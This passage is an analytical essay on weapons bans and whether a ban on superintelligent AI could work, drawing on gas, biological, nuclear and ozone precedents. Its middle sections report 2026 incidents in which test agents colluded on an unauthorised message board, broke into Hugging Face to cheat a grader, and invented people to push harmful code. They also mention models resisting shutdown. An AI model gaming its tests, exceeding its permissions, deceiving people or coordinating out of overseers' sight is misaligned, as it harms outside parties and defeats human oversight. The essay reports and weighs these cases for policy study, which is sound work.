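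Weaker armies have found more use for gas. In the 1980s Iraq used it to stop massed Iranian infantry, and later to prepare its own attacks. Some Iranian units lacked enough rifles, let alone masks. According to TWZ's *A Down and Dirty Guide to the Truths and Myths*, Iraq also contaminated artillery positions, forcing gun crews to stop and clean up or work slowly in protective gear. The Syrian government, short of soldiers and modern bombs, used gas to terrorise besieged civilians who had no protection. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* claims that President Assad was close to defeat in August 2013 when his sarin attack near Damascus stopped the rebel advance. His forces were also using artillery and aircraft, so it is hard to know how much the gas contributed.

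### The case for a taboo

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, reject the idea that states banned gas because it was useless. They point out that armed forces have often judged it useful and that the dispute over its value has never ended. The United States did not use gas in the Pacific war, even though it would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels and, by Price and Tannenwald's account, Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind.

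Historians usually give three reasons for restraint in using gas in the Second World War: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the armed forces were unready partly because of this abhorrence. Law and public opinion had set gas apart, so armies never made it a standard weapon.

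They also think the taboo owed a lot to luck. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban gas shells largely because nobody had developed any and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, American and British chemical companies exaggerated the danger of gas to win protective tariffs, and the armies' gas-warfare departments did the same to avoid closure. These warnings frightened the public so much that governments came under pressure to ban gas. Negotiators could then present each new ban as a restatement of an older one.

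Avoiding gas also became a mark of a "civilized" nation, so the taboo protected some people better than others. Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve to be called civilized. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it claimed to support the general rule against it. Price does not think that death by gas is necessarily worse than death by other weapons, but he argued in Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the taboo is worth upholding.

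These explanations can fit together. Gas was useful enough to tempt armies, but no great power thought it needed gas to win, so the stigma could be enough to dissuade them from using it. Devereaux also lists lost diplomatic support among the disadvantages of using gas. None of these cases shows a great power giving up a weapon it expected to lose without, which is what a ban on AI would require if governments are right that AI will be decisive.

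### Germs were a different case

It is harder to argue that biological weapons were useless, because American field trials suggested that they could be extremely powerful. In 1950 a US Navy ship sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria off San Francisco, and air samples suggested that nearly everyone in the city had breathed some in. In 1968 the US military tested a bacterial toxin at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific and calculated that a single weapon could cover 2,400 square kilometres, almost the area of Luxembourg, and make 30% of the people there ill. That estimate was for the conditions of the test, and an attacker could not count on the same weather.

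President Richard Nixon nevertheless renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, even for retaliation. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His administration also had military reasons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, sunlight and wind can ruin an attack, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might use germs against it. Biological weapons were also cheap, so poorer countries might learn from American research how to threaten a superpower.

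The worry about poorer countries only makes sense if the weapons work. A leading state may want to ban a powerful technology because weaker rivals could afford it. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, calls the claim that chemical and biological agents have no place in modern conflicts a "shibboleth", and notes that people made similar arguments when the United States gave up its biological weapons.

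The Soviet government valued biological weapons more highly. Scharre and Lamberth report that it was building a second generation of them as it was signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the work continued into the 1990s. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military was responsible until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

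Washington had therefore been wrong to assume that the Soviets had little reason to cheat. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaty as generally successful, with some exceptions. That rating is fair for most of the treaty's members, but generous if the aim was to restrain both superpowers.

### Weighing value against horror

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present and concluded that it has the best chance when it is both highly desirable and highly feasible. Desirability depends on how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Feasibility is greater when the rule is clear, states can follow it and see whether others do, and few states have to agree.

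Military value matters most in Scharre and Lamberth's framework. Several states have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible than gas, because they are uniquely useful. But Scharre and Lamberth reject the simple rule that states ban only useless weapons, and some of their cases are evidence against it.

| Weapon restricted | Its value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbow, 1097 and 1139 | Let a poorly trained commoner kill an armoured knight | The popes' bans failed within decades |
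| Firearms in Japan, from 1607 | High in battle, but Japan had few battles to fight | Almost vanished from warfare for 250 years |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Stop a person more reliably than ordinary bullets | Armies have mostly obeyed, though police use them |
| Large warships, 1922 | Central to naval power | Limits lasted 14 years |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | High, but surfacing to give a warning was dangerous | The rules collapsed in the Second World War |
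| Missile defences, 1972 | Might have weakened the other side's deterrent | Limits lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 |

Japan's experience shows how much a weapon's value depends on having enemies. Its rulers had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad until American warships arrived in 1853. Henry VIII of England also restricted guns, in 1523, but he reversed the policy twenty years later when he went to war with France. A government without a serious rival in AI could stop developing it more easily than the United States or China can.

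States also rarely hold back when their enemies don't. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Even an accident can start this process. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin.

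The framework is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because governments often learn a weapon's value only by using it. In 1915 nobody knew that gas would have so little effect on the war. Scharre and Lamberth see the same difficulty with military AI. Governments may refuse limits because they believe AI will transform warfare, even if that belief turns out to be exaggerated. By the time they know better, their armed forces may already depend on it. A ban on systems that nobody has built would at least avoid that dependence.

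### What governments expect from AI

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a great power will need its own advanced AI for economic and military reasons, and that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. If so, a state that stopped developing AI would lose its best defence against other states' AI as well as a weapon. A state that gives up gas can still largely protect its soldiers with masks and suits.

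Their examples come mostly from computer security. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Five months earlier, it had reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude Code tool to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign that attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. Both accounts rely on Anthropic's own statements, and Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that cites them. The accounts are good evidence that AI helps spies and defenders, but not that it would decide a conflict between great powers.

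Horowitz and Kahn think AI's value rises gradually, and in their essay for AI Frontiers they compare it with aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity. If they are right, a government would always have a reason to want the next improvement, because an old model may be of little use against a rival with a much better one.

Cheating is also less dangerous if AI's value grows gradually. A rival that secretly trained a slightly better model would gain only a slight advantage, and others would have time to respond. But if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting lead, which Horowitz and Kahn concede is possible, one secret success could be enough to secure it. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the gain from successful cheating would then be enormous, so a deal would need a much higher chance of detection. People who want a ban because they think AI will be decisive therefore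 need the strictest verification.

American officials in 2025 spoke of AI largely as a prize. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. In May, the Commerce Department cancelled the previous administration's AI export rule two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. In July, the government published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

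China published its own plan the same week. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, along with technology sharing and international rules. Dodge and Hochberg see this as a way to slow the United States while China catches up, because they expect Beijing to break any resulting rules, mainly based on its record with trade agreements. But a government can propose a treaty for selfish reasons and still keep to it if others can check its compliance. None of the official proposals that Dodge and Hochberg describe up to July 2026 would stop either country from building more powerful models.

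### Limits on weapons that states prized

States have accepted limits on weapons they valued highly. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France fixed the tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They wanted to avoid an expensive arms race that would leave none of them better off. The agreement broke down in the mid-1930s, when Japan would no longer accept a smaller share than the United States.

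From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze construction of launchers for long-range land-based missiles and restricted missile defences. In 1987 they agreed to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and a 1991 treaty reduced their nuclear arsenals. They remained enemies for most of this period, but only two governments had to agree. A ban on AI would have the same advantage as long as the United States and China remain far ahead of everyone else.

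However, both superpowers kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. They could accept limits, and even some cheating, because a few hundred extra warheads would not have changed that. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about AI, a country with last year's models would have no such guarantee against a rival that secretly built better ones. Nuclear arms control is a good precedent for slowing an expensive arms race, but a weaker one for giving up the next generation of a technology.

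Advocates of a ban can reply that a system has less value if its owner cannot control it. At Loos, the wind blew gas back onto the troops who had released it, and Nixon argued that biological weapons could also prove uncontrollable. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in which AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, yet they want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible. Their reasoning is consistent only if engineers can solve the control problem in time, or if falling behind China is worse than the risk of losing control. However, the Soviet smallpox programme shows that some governments will build a weapon they might not be able to contain.

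Advocates of a ban can also argue that governments fear losing the race more than they hope to win it. The naval powers of 1922 accepted a fixed share partly for this reason. But the same fear can start a race. Germany developed poison gas partly because it worried that France would do so first, and false newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that worry. Fear of losing supports a ban only when governments have some confidence that their rivals will stop too.

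### When a ban would make sense for the leader

A simple calculation shows how these beliefs interact. Suppose that a leading state can either race or join a ban. If it races, it expects

Race = (1 − q)[pW − (1 − p)L] − qD

Here p is its chance of winning, W is what it gains if it wins, and L is what it loses if its rival wins. The race ends in a disaster for everyone with probability q, at a cost of D. If the state joins the ban, it expects

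Ban = −c − r[(1 − q)L + qD]

where c is the cost of the benefits it gives up, and r is the chance that its rival secretly builds the banned system. The rival then either wins or causes the disaster. The table uses invented values, with c at 10 and D at 1,000.

| What the leader believes | p | W | L | q | r | Race | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will probably win, and AI is controllable | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 60 | −20 |
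| It might well lose, and losing would be terrible | 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0.1 | −75 | −30 |
| It will probably win, but might lose control | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −46 | −29 |
| The same, but it expects the rival to cheat | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −46 | −105 |

A confident leader that trusts its engineers has no reason to join a ban. Dodge and Hochberg take a similar position, and they also think cheating is nearly certain, which would make a ban even less attractive. They say American and allied control of chips and chip-making tools could last five to ten years. A leader that expected to lose its advantage after that might prefer to negotiate while still ahead, since p would be lower in a later race.

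A leader that fears losing control would join only if it could limit cheating. With the values in the third row, racing is the better choice if the chance of cheating exceeds about 19%. Better inspections could therefore change the decision even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Both governments also need to take the danger seriously, because a rival that thought AI was perfectly controllable would have more reason to cheat.

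If a government were certain that nobody could control the system, it would gain nothing by building it, even if its rival cheated. It would do better to stop alone and try to prevent others from continuing. Moderate worry is harder to turn into a ban. A government may think disaster is possible but trust its own engineers more than its rival's, and so race to make sure the more careful side gets there first. Its rival could reason the same way. The calculation leaves out this motive because it assumes that q is the same whoever builds the system.

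## Can a ban rest on what a system may do by itself?

The Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions use a test of purpose, which was designed for people who want to poison or infect others. The test works poorly when the harm comes from people who mean well. A government that races to build AI because it trusts its own engineers does not intend a disaster, and neither do the companies that build its models.

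In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox, almost certainly from a research laboratory in her building. She died the next month and is the last person known to have died of the disease. The laboratory studied the virus for peaceful reasons, so it had not broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Preventing such deaths was a job for safety rules, which apply whatever the scientist's motives.

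Suppose a company trains a model far stronger than any today to look for cancer drugs, and then loses control of it. The company passes the tests of purpose, type and quantity, because its purpose was medical, it can argue that the research needed a very capable general model, and it made only one. A ministry that built the same model to attack power grids would fail. If the danger lies in the model itself, the two projects are equally dangerous. Better inspection would not help, because the company is telling the truth about its purpose.

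A lawyer might answer that a system nobody can control is the wrong type for any purpose, much as critics said of the gas used in the Moscow theatre. Someone would first have to show that the system was uncontrollable, but once they had, its owner's purpose would hardly matter.

### A danger to its own maker

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligent system built with methods like today's would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He says a country could not use it as a weapon, because it would be "a threat actor in its own right" and as dangerous to its builder as to anyone else. He planned a bill to prohibit its development in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, and the government replied that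 this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, describes superintelligence in Persuasion as "the ultimate principal-agent problem". Economists use the term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want. An employer can dismiss a bad manager, but Miotti doubts that people could dismiss a system much more capable than they are. He prefers a prohibition to safety research alone, because even if one laboratory solved the problem, a rival could proceed without the solution.

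Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction, because good performance in training does not guarantee that a model will pursue its makers' goals in new situations. Scher and colleagues, who start from the book's thesis, describe two ways this could happen. A system might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a competitor, or it might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

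This argument holds only if systems pursue goals in ways their makers did not want, they become too capable for anyone to stop, and their makers fail to correct the fault in time. Events in the summer of 2026 provided evidence mainly about the first of these conditions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which used software tools and worked through many steps without a person approving each one. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, without access to the open internet.

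OpenAI later let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. From 11 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

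Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they thought the scoring software would also check how they got those answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the break-in did not help them.

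The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in. One paused over causing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then continued after another agent posted permission that it had no authority to give. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

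No person had ordered any of this. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The company was running the test to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they needed. Defence laboratories keep small amounts of sarin for similar reasons, so a ban based on purpose would have allowed the project.

The records also show many ordinary human failures. OpenAI had left out safeguards it uses for the public, including software that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Some employees had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know what this meant. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's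 *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She thinks stories of rogue machines credit the models with intentions they don't have and let the company avoid responsibility.

Khlaaf's criticism is a good argument for punishing careless developers, but a weaker one against a ban based on hazard, because such a ban does not require a machine to have intentions. Refrigerators have no intentions, for example, but governments banned the gases that leaked from them.

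The agents broke into other companies' computers, but *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that they didn't copy their own weights out of OpenAI. The models kept running on OpenAI's machines, where staff could switch them off. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they warn that it made mistakes and often accepted the agents' account of events.

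### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AISI had a similar experience later that month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge in them, in 122 runs altogether. To measure the models' full ability, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and it stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

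Staff then found 19 actions against real people or organisations, all between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
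| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The result therefore does not show that Mythos 5 does this in a fifth of all its work. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible unless the agents exceeded the permitted limits, but agents also exceeded them in some runs where they had everything they needed.

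AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment. AISI has not established whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. It had not instructed them to avoid deception, because it had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need the instruction. It says harm may now come from capable agents that exceed their instructions inside a laboratory, as well as from people who misuse public models.

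In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior," after the spirits who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Other examples include three intrusions by Anthropic's models and one by a Meta model, all during testing, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

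### From these agents to much stronger ones

Together, these cases are good evidence that current training does not reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. They also weaken the idea that a model must be malicious, or even have an unusual goal, before it harms someone, since the agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing grade.

These agents' actions are much weaker evidence about extinction. An agent that cheats on an exam does not necessarily want power, and none of these agents could have resisted its owners for long once the owners noticed. The agents had been trained and tested on hacking tasks, which involve breaking into systems. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

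Both sides can use that last figure. It suggests that fairly ordinary measures work, at least on present models, but a hundredfold reduction is reassuring only if the remaining failures do little harm. If a company ran a million long tasks a day and one in 100,000 went wrong, it would have ten failures a day. That would be tolerable if each failure meant changing some passwords, but not if a single one could be irreversible.

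It is also unclear whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run that contributed to its research model. That run mistakenly rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the company says it has since changed its training. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and might be the last. That is her personal view, not a finding of the joint report.

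### Bans that ignore intent

Governments have restricted dangerous things before without asking whether anyone meant harm. How much they knew at the time varied a great deal.

The best-known case is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable and barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s.

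When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, researchers were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone loss. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came two weeks later, from aircraft that had flown into the affected air. The negotiators lacked complete proof, but they had a tested chemical mechanism and a measured loss. They began cautiously, planning to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed to end production almost entirely only after the evidence improved and manufacturers developed substitutes. Asthma inhalers remained exempt for years because patients needed them.

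The Montreal Protocol's rules depend on whether a substance will reach the atmosphere, so a factory may still make a controlled chemical as an ingredient if a later reaction consumes it. An inspector can apply this hazard test without knowing anyone's motives, but nobody has yet written an equally clear one for AI.

Biologists have accepted restraint on weaker evidence. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The following year, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules. The American government began relaxing its version in the late 1970s, as experience accumulated without the feared accidents. The restraint proved stricter than necessary, but it was short, and useful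 products such as insulin made by bacteria still arrived within a decade.

Research on dangerous viruses led to a longer dispute. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, to learn whether it could cause a human pandemic. Virologists paused such work for a year, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review in December 2017.

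By then, viruses were known to escape from laboratories. SARS had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and one person died in the Beijing outbreak. But no enhanced flu virus was known to have infected anyone, and scientists disagreed widely about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had roughly a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, put the risk from his own laboratory at far less than once in 33 billion years. The government paused the funding without settling who was right.

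The call not to create mirror bacteria is closest to the proposed AI ban, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little immunity to such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise it. They thought it was at least ten years away. Some of them had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, but they now asked others not to do so unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

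The scientists who warned about mirror organisms relied on what biologists know about immunity and on laboratory work with mirror molecules, because no such organism existed to test and nobody had been harmed. Their call has no legal force, but it shows that scientists can take a harm seriously before the dangerous thing exists, and even when its makers mean well.

Little would be lost by giving up mirror bacteria, however. The scientists said work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, could continue. CFCs had substitutes, and relatively few laboratories enhance viruses. The most capable AI systems, by contrast, are the main product of some of the world's richest companies. These precedents support banning by hazard, but they also suggest that governments ask for more evidence when a ban requires greater sacrifices.

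### Is the danger speculative?

Critics say the evidence for AI is nowhere near good enough. A July 2026 reply to Miotti in Persuasion disputes each step of his argument. It denies that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale on which machines overtake people. It describes programs that write programs as the latest stage of a development that began with early computer languages, and predicts that self-improvement will level off, as nearly all real processes do. It calls the idea that a system would choose to exterminate humanity "preposterous".

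Some of this is irrelevant, because a system could be dangerous without scoring high on a single scale of intelligence. It would only need enough skill at things like hacking, persuasion and planning. Even if growth in ability eventually levels off, it might do so far above human level. The reply also says users can read a chatbot's deliberations. That is partly right, and reading them helped the investigators at OpenAI a great deal, but they did so after the break-in.

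The more damaging objection is that a ban would also give up benefits. The same AI that could design a deadly virus might develop a vaccine against it, or against every such virus. The reply in Persuasion adds asteroids, climate change and the collapse of food supplies to the disasters that advanced AI might help prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo beneficial abilities. A specialised model might still find the vaccine, but there is no guarantee that it would.

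Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power, which depends on what people let it control. Engineers can limit that power with restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, without first perfecting the model's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic loss of control as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its probability is above zero. They would focus on making society resilient, since a ban might concentrate AI in a few hands and leave everyone else poorly prepared if the ban failed.

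The break-in at Hugging Face counts against part of this account, because the agents obtained access that nobody had chosen to give them. It also supports another part, because the missing safeguards were mostly of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the term "normal accident", which means a failure that a complicated, closely connected system will produce sooner or later. If the break-in was an accident of this kind, the remedy is better engineering, though the theory also implies that engineers won't prevent every accident.

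Scher and colleagues reply that waiting for proof makes no sense when the harm could be permanent. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, though many respondents gave lower figures. These estimates are opinions that nobody can check against past cases, as an engineer can with reactor parts.

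How much the disputed probability matters is easy to calculate. Counting only people now alive, a ban saves more lives than it costs if

r × N > B × T

where r is the amount by which the ban lowers the chance of extinction, N is the world's population, B is the number of lives per year that the banned systems would have saved, and T is the length of the delay in years. Suppose that N is 8.2 billion and that the systems would save 10 million lives a year, about a sixth of all deaths. A delay of 20 years then costs 200 million lives, and the ban is worthwhile if r is above about 2.4%. If the danger is 10% and the ban removes half of it, the ban saves about 410 million lives on average. If r is one in 10,000, it saves 820,000 and costs over 200 times as many.

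People who disagree about a ban can therefore share the same values, including a wish to save as many lives as possible. Counting future generations would favour the ban, while counting other disasters that AI might prevent would weigh against it. But most of the disagreement is about r, which depends on facts about systems that do not exist. Advocates expect control to become harder as systems grow more capable, and fear that the first serious failure will be too large to correct. Critics expect small failures to come first, and engineers to learn from them as they did with aircraft.

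The incidents of 2026 were small failures that came first, as the critics would predict, and involved some of the most capable models of the time, as the advocates would predict. Repeating the same tests on each new generation of models, with and without safeguards, would show whether control is improving. Researchers could also test in a sealed simulation whether agents that will break into a company to pass an exam will do something much worse. METR's investigators could not run this test on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

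## Can law restrict knowledge as well as materials?

The engineers who trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack still know how to make another. A ban on a dangerous kind of model would be easier to enforce if such knowledge stayed with a few people. Governments have tried to confine knowledge about weapons since the 1940s with secrecy laws, export licences and criminal penalties. Some attempts worked for decades, while others failed within days.

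### How far the treaties reach

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop biological weapons, but Article I does not mention research, and the treaty does not say where research ends and development begins. A 1969 British draft would also have banned research "aimed at production" of such weapons, but the final treaty left this out. The phrase would have been hard to apply, because a scientist studying how anthrax gets past the lungs' defences may do much the same experiments for a vaccine as for a bomb.

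Both treaties also forbid members to help others get the banned weapons. The BWC's clause on assistance names only states, groups of states and international organisations. The CWC's broader clause covers helping "anyone", "in any way". A government whose chemists taught a militia to make sarin would break the CWC even if it supplied no chemicals. Publishing a professor's paper on insecticides related to nerve agents would not be a breach, and both treaties encourage members to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes. Passing on information, much like passing on chlorine, is a breach only when the purpose is a weapon.

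### Secret from the moment of discovery

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any law required it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American law might restrict AI, Mark and Scher (2025) recount that, starting in 1940, Leo Szilard and other scientists withheld several papers from publication. The most important was probably the one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it.

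The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the United States. Its category of Restricted Data covers all information on making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies as soon as someone has the idea, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

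The main court test came in 1979, when the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the principle from public documents, interviews and factory tours. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He reasoned that mistakenly banning the article would restrict the magazine's freedom, but mistakenly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

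The ban lasted less than six months. In September a newspaper in the same city printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November. Officials had confirmed that his guesses were largely right by suing. No appeal court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

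The United States had kept the principle out of print for 28 years, although the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. Publication did little visible harm. Even a reader who fully understood the article still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build the fission bomb that sets off the fusion fuel.

### Patents, exports and lessons in bomb-making

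Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office withholds a patent and orders the inventor to keep quiet if a government agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. Some 6,000 such orders are in force, many on work that the government paid for. Orders on private work have been harder to sustain. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device, but officials withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested. The law also depends on inventors applying for patents, so it does not stop someone who publishes first.

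Export controls apply even to people who never seek a patent. American rules cover technical information as well as goods. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may count as shipping it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data from an Air Force project on drones. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received four years in prison.

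Roth's project was unusual for a university. Since 1985, American policy has left fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it, and export rules exempt information that is already public.

A 1999 American statute makes it a crime to explain how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the person explaining intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the pupil intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Jarrett William Smith, a soldier in Kansas, pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing instructions for explosives online and received two and a half years. A chemistry teacher can explain the same reactions to a class, because the offence depends on intent or knowledge. The statute comes closest to applying the CWC's test of purpose to information, but like that test, it is hard to apply when a writer publishes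 to strangers and claims to want nothing from them.

### Bird flu on its way to the printers

Before the US government stopped funding experiments like those on bird flu in ferrets, it tried to keep parts of the results out of print. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had submitted one to *Nature*. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that both journals leave out the methods and the mutations that let the virus spread. The full papers would go only to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to choose these people and bind them to secrecy. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

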